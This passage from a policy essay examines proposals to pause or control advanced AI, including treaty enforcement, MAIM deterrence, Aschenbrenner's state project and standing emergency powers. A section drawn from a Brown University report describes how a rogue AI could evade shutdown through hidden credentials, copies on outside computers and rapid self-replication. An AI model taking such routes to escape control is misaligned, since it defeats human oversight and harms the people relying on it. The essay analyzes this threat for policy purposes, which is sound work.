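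Other provisions weaken these safeguards. Sanctions must come first only "outside of emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a government preparing to bomb a data center would surely say it faced an emergency. The agreement also presumes that any unauthorized training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, although companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main limit by mid-2025 without causing a catastrophe. The Executive Council would review each strike afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. The most alarmed member could still attack before anyone else agreed, which is the situation the unilateralist's curse describes.

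A government that ratified the agreement would accept these rules in advance, even for strikes on its own territory, but one that stayed out would not have accepted them. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defense in the UN Charter and cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These precedents show that states carry out such attacks, but not that the law permits them, since training an AI model is no more an armed attack than building a laboratory is. Striking a non-member would therefore be an extraordinary measure even if every member's parliament had approved the agreement.

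Yudkowsky accepted a much larger danger in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wanted governments to declare that preventing extinction from AI was a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would run some risk of one to stop large training runs. The risk would come from a nuclear-armed state retaliating after a strike on its data center, though he did not propose that the strike itself be nuclear.

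Whether that risk makes sense depends on how dangerous the particular data center is. Suppose a full nuclear war would kill half of humanity, and count only people alive now. Someone certain that the data center will kill everyone should accept even a certain war to stop it. If the chance is 10 percent, a strike that was sure to work would save lives on average only if it raised the risk of war by less than 20 percentage points. If the chance is one in a thousand, the limit falls to 0.2 points. Even someone who thinks AI in general is very likely to cause extinction may doubt that this data center will cause it this year. That judgment would probably rest on secret intelligence, as the case for invading Iraq did.

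### What the monitoring would cost

In a 2024 report, researchers from universities, civil society and industry proposed that governments monitor the computing power that trains advanced AI. The investor Peter Thiel derided the proposal as a blueprint for totalitarianism that could reach every keystroke on every computer. New Humanist says Thiel's description sounds hyperbolic, but notes the report's own warning that such a system could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". All three harms appear in different parts of the draft agreement.

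Counting and inspecting chips is the mildest part of enforcing a pause. The inspectors would mostly track machines that few individuals can afford, whereas Bostrom's Panopticon would track every person on Earth. American regulators already keep two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and meat companies may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present. Privacy would still suffer somewhat, since inspectors could examine training data that might include medical or banking records. Scher and colleagues propose logging inspectors' access and forbidding them to remove any data.

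The limits on research would do more harm to civil liberties. Under the agreement, a scientist could face punishment for publishing an algorithm or teaching it to students. The nearest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. Nobody knows whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so the intrusive checks would be severe but fall on a fairly small group. They also suggest in a footnote that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

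The danger of entrenching the powerful comes from the Executive Council. Brazil's congress, for example, might ratify one text, and the United States and China could later amend it without Brazil's consent. If Brazil objected and left, it would lose its large clusters and could still face Protective Actions. One useful safeguard is that although the head of the technical body can tighten some limits immediately, the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, but the agreement as a whole has no such expiry.

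The agreement would give authoritarian governments an internationally approved reason to watch scientists. Scher and colleagues concede that it could be misused, but they argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That comparison persuades only people who expect superintelligence soon, since anyone who thinks it is many decades away would have to accept the burden of monitoring now for a benefit that is far off.

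### A ban by law or a shutdown by decree

Applied to the five proposals, the working test gives mixed results.

| Proposal | Bypasses legislatures or courts? | Suspends rights? | Uses force? | Depends on secrecy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | No for the voluntary pause; unclear for the moratorium | No for the voluntary pause | No | No |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | No, if legislatures ratify the agreements | Restricts the use of large computers | Yes, against violators | Partly, for finding violators |
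| Draft agreement, 2025 | Partly, because the council can amend it | Yes, for some research and publishing | Yes, as a last resort | Partly, for finding violators |
| Statement, 2025, and Miotti, 2026 | No, if legislatures pass the ban | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Not in itself |

A ban by statute or treaty can therefore be fairly ordinary until somebody breaks it. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, a higher threshold than most laws face. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in the United States and Britain have introduced bills to ban superintelligent AI. *Bernie Sanders Proposes Banning Superintelligent AI and Imprisoning Developers for 20 Years* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Senator Sanders proposed 20-year prison terms for developers. That penalty is harsh, but Congress would have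 to pass the law and prosecutors would have to prove each case in court.

Vague wording could still make an ordinary law dangerous. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the Sanders bill would ban. If so, developers could go to prison for products on sale now. A numerical limit like 10²⁴ operations would be clearer, but lawmakers would have to keep revising it as training methods improved.

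The American government has already shut models down without such a law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, although the country had no mandatory national framework for AI companies. Mythos returned later that month in a limited form with added safeguards. The order was quick and partly temporary, but no legislature had debated when officials could issue one or how long it could last. It is therefore closer to emergency politics than a statutory ban would be on the first part of the test.

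Members of Britain's House of Lords proposed a law that would give the government the power, before any emergency, to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the proposal on September 11, 2026, and the Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). Its reason was that blocking a model inside Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, citing the BBC). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about the dangers of AI, sympathized with the decision. He thinks a switch in one country would not work without the cooperation of AI providers and the companies that run the infrastructure (Monitor 2026, *Britanski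 parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*, in Slovenian).

In securitization theory's terms, the peers made a securitizing move and the government, the audience with the power to act, rejected it. This is only a partial counterexample to the fear that warnings about AI easily produce emergency powers, because the government objected that the switch would be ineffective, not that it would be oppressive.

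A month later the same government tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and impose sanctions on those that refused. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, complains that ministers introduced it at the last substantive stage, so Parliament would probably have one day to examine it. The amendment is ordinary legislation by the test, but the test does not capture Smith's complaint, because legislators can follow the normal procedure and still hardly discuss a law.

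Prime Minister Andy Burnham prefers international agreement for the larger problem. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which his office published on November 30, 2026, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. None of those aims is an extraordinary measure or a pause. Burnham also warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, in which case principles planned for 2027 could come too late.

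### Could American officials pull the plug?

Many people assume that a government could cut the electricity if an AI system escaped its operators' control. In the United States, officials could not do so both quickly and lawfully, as Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a report from Brown University. They describe six steps that people might take, from the mildest to the harshest:

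1. The developer detects the problem through monitoring.
2. The developer or cloud provider cuts the system's network access and cancels its passwords.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data center's operator shuts down the building.
5. The government compels internet companies to disconnect it.
6. The government or a utility cuts off the power.

Each step can fail. The system may have created passwords nobody knows about, or copies of it may be running on computers the developer does not control. Cutting the power may have no effect for some time, because backup generators and batteries kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. If the companies involved refuse to act, the realistic option is a court order, which takes time. None of these steps works if the system can copy itself to new computers faster than officials can find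 the copies.

Colgan and colleagues focus on a moderately dangerous system, such as a hacking agent that has broken into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. They set aside threats to civilization as a whole because officials facing one might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. This is uncomfortable for anyone who opposes emergency powers, because without a lawful way to act in a disaster, officials are likely to act unlawfully, with no rules on who decides or when the powers end.

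### A pause now or harsher powers later

On one reading, an enforced pause suspends ordinary freedoms. People can normally study a subject, publish what they learn and buy computers without official permission. The draft agreement would withdraw part of that freedom for everyone, possibly for decades, to prevent a harm that has not happened and that many experts think unlikely. Scher and colleagues accept that bans on research are normally a bad idea but argue that no milder measure would work, which is also how governments usually defend emergency powers.

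On the other reading, a pause now would spare people worse controls later. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three every year. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to shrink at the same rate, to about five chips after one year, one chip after two and a half, and less than the power of a single top gaming graphics card from 2022 after five. Inspectors would then have to watch private homes instead of data centers, which would bring the pause much closer to Bostrom's Panopticon.

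Waiting would also force governments to control more than training. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to stop people from running it, which takes much less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that the places that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than those that could have trained it. Scher and colleagues designed their rules for the models of 2025, which did not seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. Models are much better now, so a pause that began today would probably need stricter checks on how people use existing ones.

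The argument for acting early is strong on one point, which is that monitoring gets harder with time. But the limit shrinks because of research, so a pause that stopped only large training runs would need ever more intrusive monitoring as algorithms improved. To keep the monitoring light, governments would also have to restrict research and publishing, which is the part of the draft that most clearly suspends rights. Campaigners therefore probably cannot promise both light monitoring and free research over a long pause.

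Supporters of acting early also assume that governments that wait will use harsh powers later. The American order of June 2026 suggests that they may, although officials eased it within weeks. The British refusal suggests that governments may also do too little. A short pause with a fixed end would fit this mixed evidence better than an indefinite one. Scher and colleagues reply that five years might not be long enough to solve alignment. An expiry date would still allow a longer pause, but its supporters would have to win the argument again.

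Legislators who reject any pause could still prepare for an emergency. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. A statute could address both by, for example, letting a named official disconnect a data center for a few days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer. This would be a standing emergency power, with the risks Sanchez saw in cameras that police need a warrant to switch on. But it would apply to only a few buildings, and people could challenge it in court before anyone had used it.

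## What happens when AI risk is argued as a matter of national security?

Campaigners for a pause on AI say that humanity is in danger. Since 2024, some writers with roots in the existential-risk field have instead emphasized the danger to the state, telling officials in Washington that the United States could lose everything if a rival builds superintelligence first. Governments are more receptive to this claim because they already have agencies, budgets and laws for dealing with hostile states, and very little for dealing with dangers to the species. But fear of a rival gives each government a reason to build superintelligence faster, whereas a shared fear of the technology itself would give them a reason to stop together.

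### Aschenbrenner's race with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a paper on existential risk and economic growth before he joined OpenAI, where he worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. In June 2024, after leaving the company, he published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He also set up an investment firm to invest in AI. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), noted his roots in effective altruism.

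His forecast concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at every kind of mental work. He expected AI agents to start automating software engineering widely by 2027 or 2028. Vast numbers of them would then do AI research and make a decade's progress in a year, which he called an intelligence explosion. He expected superintelligence by 2030. In *IV. The Project* (2024), the essay on government, he predicted that the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027 and that the state would take charge by 2028. The technical forecast has held up well so far.

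In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to explain why a lead in AI would matter so much. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argued that superintelligent researchers would make decades of military advances in a few years, so a lead of one to three years in AI could be just as decisive. The leading country might even find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could fire them.

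He did not think the American lead was safe. In ten years China had added about as much electrical capacity as the United States has, so it could build larger data centers. Its spies could also steal American companies' methods, which were badly guarded.

Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead would make AI safer. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that its systems were under control, but a country two months ahead would not risk it. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He reasoned that arms control was stable in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so cheating by building a few more gained little. But if a few months' lead in AI decided everything, cheating would bring an enormous advantage. He therefore wanted the United States to pull clearly ahead and then offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and give up competing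 in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference.

He expected the government to create what he called "The Project" in order to win. AI companies would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their work under arrangements like the Pentagon's contracts with Boeing, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave.

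His best argument for the Project is that, if superintelligence is a weapon, a private company that builds it gives its chief executive an arsenal outside voters' control, whereas generals and presidents answer to courts, elections and laws. He pointed out that Congress and even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and he suggested that the Senate confirm the new project's top officials. Under the working test, the Project's funding is ordinary, but its secrecy and its control over researchers are extraordinary.

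Aschenbrenner said his main claim was descriptive, because he thought the government would step in whatever anyone wanted. But he also called the Project the only sane option and wrote that AGI is "an existential challenge for the national security of the United States". His essays are therefore a classic securitizing move, with a state and its allies as the referent object and China as the threat.

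The safety benefit depends on leaders stopping for six months after telling the country that second place means ruin. They would have to be sure how far behind China was, and governments are poor judges of this. Around 1960, many American officials believed a "missile gap" favored the Soviet Union, when the United States was well ahead.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Aschenbrenner expected that rivals would be tempted to disable the leader's computers before the lead became permanent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its proposal on that temptation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, was then running Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. They agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence is a national-security matter, but they think a government project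 to win the race would be a disaster. They argue that satellites could easily spot its huge desert compound, that many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese citizens, and that China would not wait passively while the Americans finished.

In place of a race, they propose deterrence modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues named their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The reasoning has four steps:

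1. A government learns that a rival is trying to build an AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else.
2. If the rival loses control of the AI, every country is in danger. If it keeps control, the other countries are at its mercy. The government's survival is at risk either way.
3. The government can wreck the project fairly cheaply, because large data centers are fragile and hard to hide.
4. The rival knows this, expects any such project to fail, and does not attempt it.

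Hendrycks and colleagues maintain that this is already the situation between the superpowers and that it requires only a shared understanding, not long treaty negotiations. Each state would act for its own survival, but the result could protect everyone by delaying superintelligence, whoever was building it. Hendrycks and colleagues are openly worried about extinction. They recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and they fear that governments in an AI race would accept a risk above 10 percent.

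A government must first find out what AI companies are doing, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying on most of them would take only an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program. What the government does next depends on how far it is willing to climb an "escalation ladder".

| Rung | Examples | Extraordinary features |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, spying on their devices and buildings | Secrecy |
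| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, quietly spoiling its training, making chips fail more often | Secrecy, damage to property |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, attacking the computers of data centers or power plants | Damage that the victim can see |
| Physical attack | Striking data centers or the power plants that supply them | Military force |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centers, threatening targets unrelated to AI | Military force and a risk of general war |

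Every rung has at least one feature of an extraordinary measure, so the strategy relies entirely on extraordinary measures. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat will make the higher rungs unnecessary. Legislatures would have little say in the lower rungs. American law, for example, lets a president order covert action as long as the president reports it in secret to the intelligence committees of Congress.

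This kind of deterrence has to be maintained. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to know what steps the other would take as a conflict escalates, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the opening of a war. They want developers to build data centers far from cities, and governments to stop chip smuggling so that only fairly rational states can join the contest. They also advise governments against burying data centers for protection. In 1972 the superpowers limited missile defenses for a similar reason, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might attack. They add that building a huge computer underground would take three to five times as long as building it above ground. Inspections would help governments tell a dangerous project from a data center that runs a chatbot. AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether the site was following the rules.

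### Would the threat of sabotage work?

MAIM needs much better intelligence than nuclear deterrence does. A country hit by nuclear weapons can retaliate even if it missed every sign of the attack, but a government that relies on sabotage has to notice a rival's project and act before it is finished. Skeptics doubt that governments could do this, because the decisive advance might be a better algorithm, or many AI systems doing research on chips that look from outside like any others.

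Hendrycks and colleagues argue that espionage is easy enough for rival governments to monitor each other's AI projects, and they propose inspections for the longer run. But they also urge governments to help AI companies protect their models from terrorists and thieves, which would make it harder for rivals to spy on those companies. Inspections could solve that problem, but only if the rivals agreed to them, which would require some of the negotiation that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

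The size of the prize also makes deterrence harder. Suppose a government thinks superintelligence would be worth a hundred times what the project costs. It should then go ahead if it has better than a 1 percent chance of finishing, so its rivals would have to be able to stop it more than 99 times out of 100. The highest rung of escalation changes this sum, because a government that risks a war has much more to lose than the price of a data center. But the deterrent then gets much of its strength from the measures that everyone most wants to avoid.

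Covert sabotage, the mildest way to stop a project, may not deter at all. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong for no clear reason, which gives saboteurs cover. But a developer that blames bad luck will try again. Open sabotage is a clearer warning but is more likely to provoke retaliation. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues propose publishing the escalation ladder in advance, preparing cyberattacks so that states don't have to use missiles, and keeping data centers away from towns. These steps would reduce deaths in a limited exchange, but they would do less to stop a government from retaliating when it believes it has lost its chance at the most powerful technology in history.

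It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues care most about the point where AI systems take over AI research completely, which they call an intelligence recursion. If 10,000 copies of a system each worked 100 times as fast as a person, even a tenfold overall speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year. But companies hand research over to AI gradually, so no particular day marks the end of human involvement. Hendrycks and colleagues set no numerical limit like the one in the draft treaty on superintelligence, and they list defining the thresholds among the "wicked" problems that have no final solution. They would use the threat of sabotage to get rivals to accept inspections, which could then settle which projects were acceptable.

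The historical record gives mixed support to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The paper cites the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges and the American debate in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear program. The United States decided against attacking, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A superpower can therefore seriously consider sabotaging a rival that is close to a decisive weapon and still hold back. Iran, which was much weaker than its attackers, suffered both Stuxnet and the airstrikes of 2025. Sabotage seems a more believable threat against a weaker country than between the United States and China, the case MAIM was designed for.

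### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, took up the national-security argument. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* opens with a call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the AI industry's orders its highest priority rating, which puts them ahead of other customers' orders.

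The plan involved less secrecy than its name suggests. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the project would have to consist of contracts with companies, and compared it to the Apollo program. Congress funded the Moon landings openly, and a program of that kind easily passes the working test. The commission asked federal auditors to look into safety testing of Chinese consumer products and medical devices, but it recommended no work on making AGI safe. Aschenbrenner had at least wanted a lead so that researchers would have time for safety.

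The commission's premise was that China was already racing. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that a commissioner, Jacob Helberg, said so outright. Obsolete, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, called the evidence "threadbare". Chinese companies were certainly building strong models and competing for customers, but an American crash program would be urgent only if the Chinese state had staked its survival on reaching AGI first.

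*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) drew on a year of research into how to set up and secure such an effort. It cited both Aschenbrenner and the commission as signs of growing support, and claimed that Chinese agents had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory.

### Does the warning create the race?

Other people in the AI safety community answered Aschenbrenner with the Copenhagen School's ideas. They said he was helping to create the race he claimed to describe, because the Project would exist only if enough officials came to believe that national survival depended on it. They noted that his essays mention "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and that the existential race in them is with China. They also relied on Nathan Sears, who found that the great powers of the twentieth century tended to fail to deal with threats to all humanity when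 national framings won out.

On this argument, leaders who think second place is fatal will race even without a rival. The Manhattan Project, for example, went on after the Allies learned that Germany had no bomb. A government AGI project would also make decisions in secret, where scientists who urge caution lose influence, as many atomic scientists did after 1945. And since Aschenbrenner thinks AGI will cost trillions of dollars, governments that did not regard it as a matter of survival might never pay for it. A pause would then require less sacrifice than he assumes, because governments would only be giving up a huge expense they had not yet chosen.

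His critics also use his military forecast to argue against him. If superintelligence could destroy a nuclear arsenal, a nuclear power that saw its rival getting close to building it would have a strong reason to attack first, so both sides would be safer if neither built it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much the same premise, but they conclude that it leads to a standoff of mutual threats, while these critics want cooperation.

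The critics are persuasive that the race is not inevitable, but less so about how much the framing matters. Intense rivalry alone could cause both the national-security language and the failure to cooperate, in which case changing the language would achieve little. Rival governments have also cooperated while pursuing their own security. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 largely because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Some readers of the exchange sided with Aschenbrenner because they could not see governments uniting behind humanity in the few years they thought were left.

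A 2021 study by the political scientist Jinghan Zeng found that China's central government had presented AI as a security matter mainly to mobilize local officials, companies and the public, and warned that this could work against Beijing's own goals. Daniel Mügge described a similar drift toward security arguments in the European Union's digital regulation. So officials were using this language well before *Situational Awareness*, for purposes that had little to do with extinction. That weakens the charge that writers on AI safety started the race, but it also means that when an American government talks of winning, it is addressing a Chinese government already inclined to see AI as a security matter.

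### Safety language and military standards

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the AI industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and safety organizations have helped to lower the standards for military technology. Regulators set and test limits on acceptable risk for nuclear plants and aircraft. In civil aviation, a failure that would destroy the plane should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Khlaaf and Myers West use the term "safety revisionism" for AI developers' practice of replacing such limits with vague language of their own. In their view, talk of an arms race and of speculative existential dangers then makes it seem reckless to wait for proper testing.

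In this way, an existential warning can loosen an ordinary rule without any declared emergency. A procurement officer who accepts a language model for choosing targets, based on tests that would not be accepted from an aircraft maker, has relaxed a safeguard just as a decree would. It is harder to show that safety language caused the change. Armies wanted AI for speed and advantage before anyone argued to them that it could cause extinction, and many people who worry about extinction oppose military uses. Khlaaf and Myers West have a stronger case when they say that the companies have come to decide how much risk is acceptable, which they think should be a matter for democratic debate.

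### Do governments listen to anything else?

Defenders of the security framing reply that nothing else has moved governments. Aschenbrenner cites the spring of 2020. In late February hardly any American politician took Covid-19 seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The nearest example in AI is the American controls on selling advanced chips to China, which began in 2022 and which officials justified on national security grounds. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers more than any safety rule has slowed American ones. Safety advocates frustrated with Congress add that defense officials can persuade politicians who dismiss talk of extinction as a left-wing cause.

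Covid-19 also shows the drawbacks of emergency action, since Aschenbrenner himself called the response late, crude and blunt. And governments can act on shared dangers without naming an enemy. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though cheap substitutes made that much easier than stopping AI would be.

Treating AI as a security matter can also exempt it from ordinary law. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defense or national-security purposes. If officials come to treat the most powerful models as weapons, they may become more willing to control them, but without the public rules that would otherwise have applied.

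### What governments have accepted

Governments have adopted the language of national security much more readily than extraordinary measures. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would leave aside bias and freedom of speech. The change narrowed the institute's agenda but gave it no power to suspend anybody's rights. Four months later the American government also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

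The commission's proposal was a securitizing move addressed to Congress, which alone could fund the program. Two years later, private companies still build the leading American models. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, but it was meant to speed up scientific research with AI. The commission's priorities may have changed, since its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* begins with a proposal to combine the agencies that enforce export controls and sanctions. No government has announced MAIM as its policy either, although a government that practiced covert sabotage would be unlikely to announce it.

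On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", after his preferred name for AI. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, Clayton will lead it, and its members include Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. But Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that Clayton and Ferguson would lead it together. The task force will coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and consult consumers, religious organizations, public interest groups and companies. It reports to the president and his chief of staff.

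Trump justified the Force by comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution and the internet. He presented AI as an opportunity, so the announcement was not a securitizing move in the strict sense, and it included no extraordinary measures. The week before, he had announced a voluntary accord under which AI companies would largely police themselves. The Commerce Department's June order, which took two of Anthropic's models offline, was much closer to emergency politics than anything the Force has been asked to do.

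Still, by putting the head of the intelligence agencies in charge of AI, Trump has gone some way toward the settled kind of securitization that Hansen described, without claiming that anyone's survival is at stake. Clayton's agencies work largely in secret, so if the Force later gains powers of its own, the public may learn of them only after officials have used them.

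## What do existential-risk organizations ask governments to do, and what have governments done?

Existential-risk organizations mostly ask governments for reports, audits, treaties and better plans, which are far less drastic than worldwide surveillance or an airstrike on a data center. Some also want officials to have emergency powers ready before a crisis, and those requests bear most directly on whether the field invites emergency politics.

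Twelve documents give a rough idea of the balance. Each makes a specific request to a government, legislature or international body, and each comes from an organization that works on extinction or global catastrophe or has the public support of one. Legislators wrote three of them, two American bills and an amendment to a British bill. Nine date from 2024 to 2026, and the other three are undated. The selection is not random. Nine of the documents concern AI, most address American or British officials, and none comes from the Center for AI Safety, GovAI (a British research center on AI policy) or the Simon Institute (which works with the United Nations in Geneva).

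### Treaties, reporting rules and audits

Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, set out five steps for improving the international governance of catastrophic risks. Most involve research and coordination, such as finding policies that reduce several risks at once and strengthening the UN's ability to look ahead. Kemp also co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, so the field's requests come partly from one of its best-known critics.

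The boldest step is to explore "tail risk treaties", under which states would quickly do more if early warning signs of a catastrophic change appeared. A climate treaty of this kind might tighten limits on emissions as soon as an ice sheet began to collapse. Like an emergency power, it would produce fast action with little debate at the time. But states would have debated the trigger and the response beforehand, so leaders would have less discretion over what counts as an emergency.

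*Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, the latest annual report from the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organization, covers climate change, biodiversity loss, weapons of mass destruction, military uses of AI and asteroids. Its contributors (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025) agree that the world needs better global governance. The Planetary Security Initiative (2026) summarizes their advice as a move from reacting to crises toward anticipating them, through stronger multilateral institutions and law. This advice is close to what Corry called riskification.

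On engineered pandemics, the field's best-known request is that companies that make DNA to order screen each order by comparing it with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Bostrom also favored this. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that rule. None of the twelve documents deals with screening, but a condition on a research grant clearly has none of the features of an extraordinary measure.

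Incident reporting is the most common request on AI. In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks, asked Britain to introduce it. Shaffer Shane noted in *AI incident reporting* that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents in AI systems since 2014. Authorities in aviation and medicine already collect and investigate such reports.

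The Future of Life Institute wants stricter rules for the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, including audits, licenses and assessment before release. Developers would have to prove that a system was fit for release. A license restricts companies more than a reporting rule does, because they cannot sell the product until officials approve it. However, governments already license drugs, airliners and nuclear plants.

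In November 2024 the institute joined ten other groups in asking congressional leaders to finish work on AI bills that committees had already approved. SIIA's *11 Group Letter to Congressional Leadership on AI Bills* (2024) was signed by safety groups and by the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body. The request relied on the ordinary legislative process and was far from emergency politics.

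The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, thinks reporting is not enough. Its *AI security policy* points out that no American agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them, and that no federal plan covers a system that crosses a dangerous threshold. The group wants governments to prepare for such a crisis and develop tools such as chip tracking and power grid monitoring. Like the chip register in the draft agreement on superintelligence, these tools would mostly track machines rather than people.

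### Requests for standing emergency powers

Five of the twelve documents ask for a standing emergency power, meaning one that a legislature grants in advance for officials to use in a crisis.

The oldest of these powers comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president make companies fill government orders first, and it lets agencies subsidize the production of scarce goods. In May 2025, Jared Brown, who runs Global Shield, a nonprofit concerned with global catastrophic risk, urged a Senate committee to renew the act, which was due to expire on September 30. In *The DPA and Preparing the Nation for Global Catastrophic Risk*, Brown (2025) called its powers "existentially necessary" and said that federal plans for worst cases, from a world war to a pandemic, all rely on them.

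Brown also wanted Congress to watch the powers more closely. The Defense Department reportedly uses the priority power hundreds of thousands of times a year, far more often than Congress can follow, and a committee that Congress created in 2009 to coordinate the act's use has failed to report regularly. Brown therefore asked for a registry of every use. The act is an example of the settled emergency power that Hansen described, and here an existential-risk organization wanted to keep the power but make its use easier to monitor. Brown also asked to loosen an ordinary rule. Companies that join the government's crisis plans through voluntary agreements already get some protection from antitrust law, and Brown wanted those agreements to be easier to set up.

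In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience asked for much more than the incident reports it had wanted a year earlier. According to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary, the think tank warned that the British government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis and was relying on voluntary promises from companies. It wanted a British AI bill to let the government demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. TIME's examples of the disasters the think tank had in mind, disrupted infrastructure and a terrorist attack, fall far short of extinction. Neither account mentions how long the powers would last.

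The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House in July 2026, is more specific. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the main limit in the draft agreement on superintelligence. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), all of them would have to report serious safety incidents, and the larger ones would also have to undergo yearly audits. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", but only within limits:

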